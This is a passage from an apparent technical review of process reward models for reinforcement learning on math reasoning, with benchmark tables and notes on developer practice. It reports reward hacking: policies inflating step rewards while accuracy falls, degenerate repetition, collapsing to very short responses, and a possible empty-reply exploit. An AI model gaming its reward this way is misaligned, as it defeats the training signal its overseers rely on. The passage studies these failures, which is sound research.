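and the reward for step t is log(1 − h_t). The rewards for a complete trace add up to log S_T, the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct.

In the constructed trace below, the second step is doubtful.

| Step | h_t | Reward | Chance of still being on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.43 |

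Because no reward is above zero, later good steps can't make up for the second one, and padding can't raise the total. This is the product rule that Lightman and colleagues used for selection, written as a sum of logarithms so that standard training code can use it.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and with several others. The averages below are across six benchmarks. PQM is an earlier PRM that learns to rank the steps within a trace.

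| Step reward | Without an answer check | With an answer check |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional | 48.5% | 49.7% |

On all six benchmarks, the policy trained only on conditional rewards scored higher than the one trained only on the answer check. Some of these benchmarks are small, and adding the answer check lowered the conditional method's AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

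With the ordinary PRM and PQM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and the policies repeated themselves. One policy correctly derived that the middle term of a nine-term arithmetic sequence is 9, but gave the sum as 9 · 99 instead of 81 and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. The policy trained on conditional rewards didn't collapse. It also used more phrases such as "let's check" as training went on, which is evidence against the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that step rewards would prevent self-correction from emerging.

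This is a real test under optimisation, but the paper doesn't give the number of updates, so the run may have been too short to reveal a late collapse like PURE's. A longer run might also find a weakness in the reward itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, but without an answer check, the learned estimate at the end of the trace is the whole reward, and a policy can still gain by inflating it. An empty reply might also score well. If the model gives a harmless opening sentence a low probability of ruining the solution, h₁ and the total are both close to 0, the highest possible reward.

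Taking logarithms was not enough to prevent hacking. When the researchers used the logarithms of ordinary PRM scores, the policy's responses became very short. Using 1 − h_t without the logarithm also failed. (These two variants have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks, so there may be an error in the table.)

Tying the scores to the outcome was not enough either. When the researchers trained the conditional model without labels for where the first error occurred, its best-of-N accuracy on MATH fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. The model therefore depends heavily on the error labels, which came from Math-Shepherd. By definition, it also treats every step in a trace with a right answer as sound, so it would learn to approve the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues describe.

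The method works outside mathematics when it is trained on labels from other subjects. Trained on VersaPRM's data, it beat an ordinary PRM by 2.0 to 6.1 points at best-of-64 in biology, business, health, history and physics. The team did not test it with reinforcement learning in these subjects.

### What developers do

DeepSeek used learned reward models in training R1 for general helpfulness and safety, not reasoning. It added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders are not given the chain of thought during reinforcement learning,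 so they cannot score its steps.
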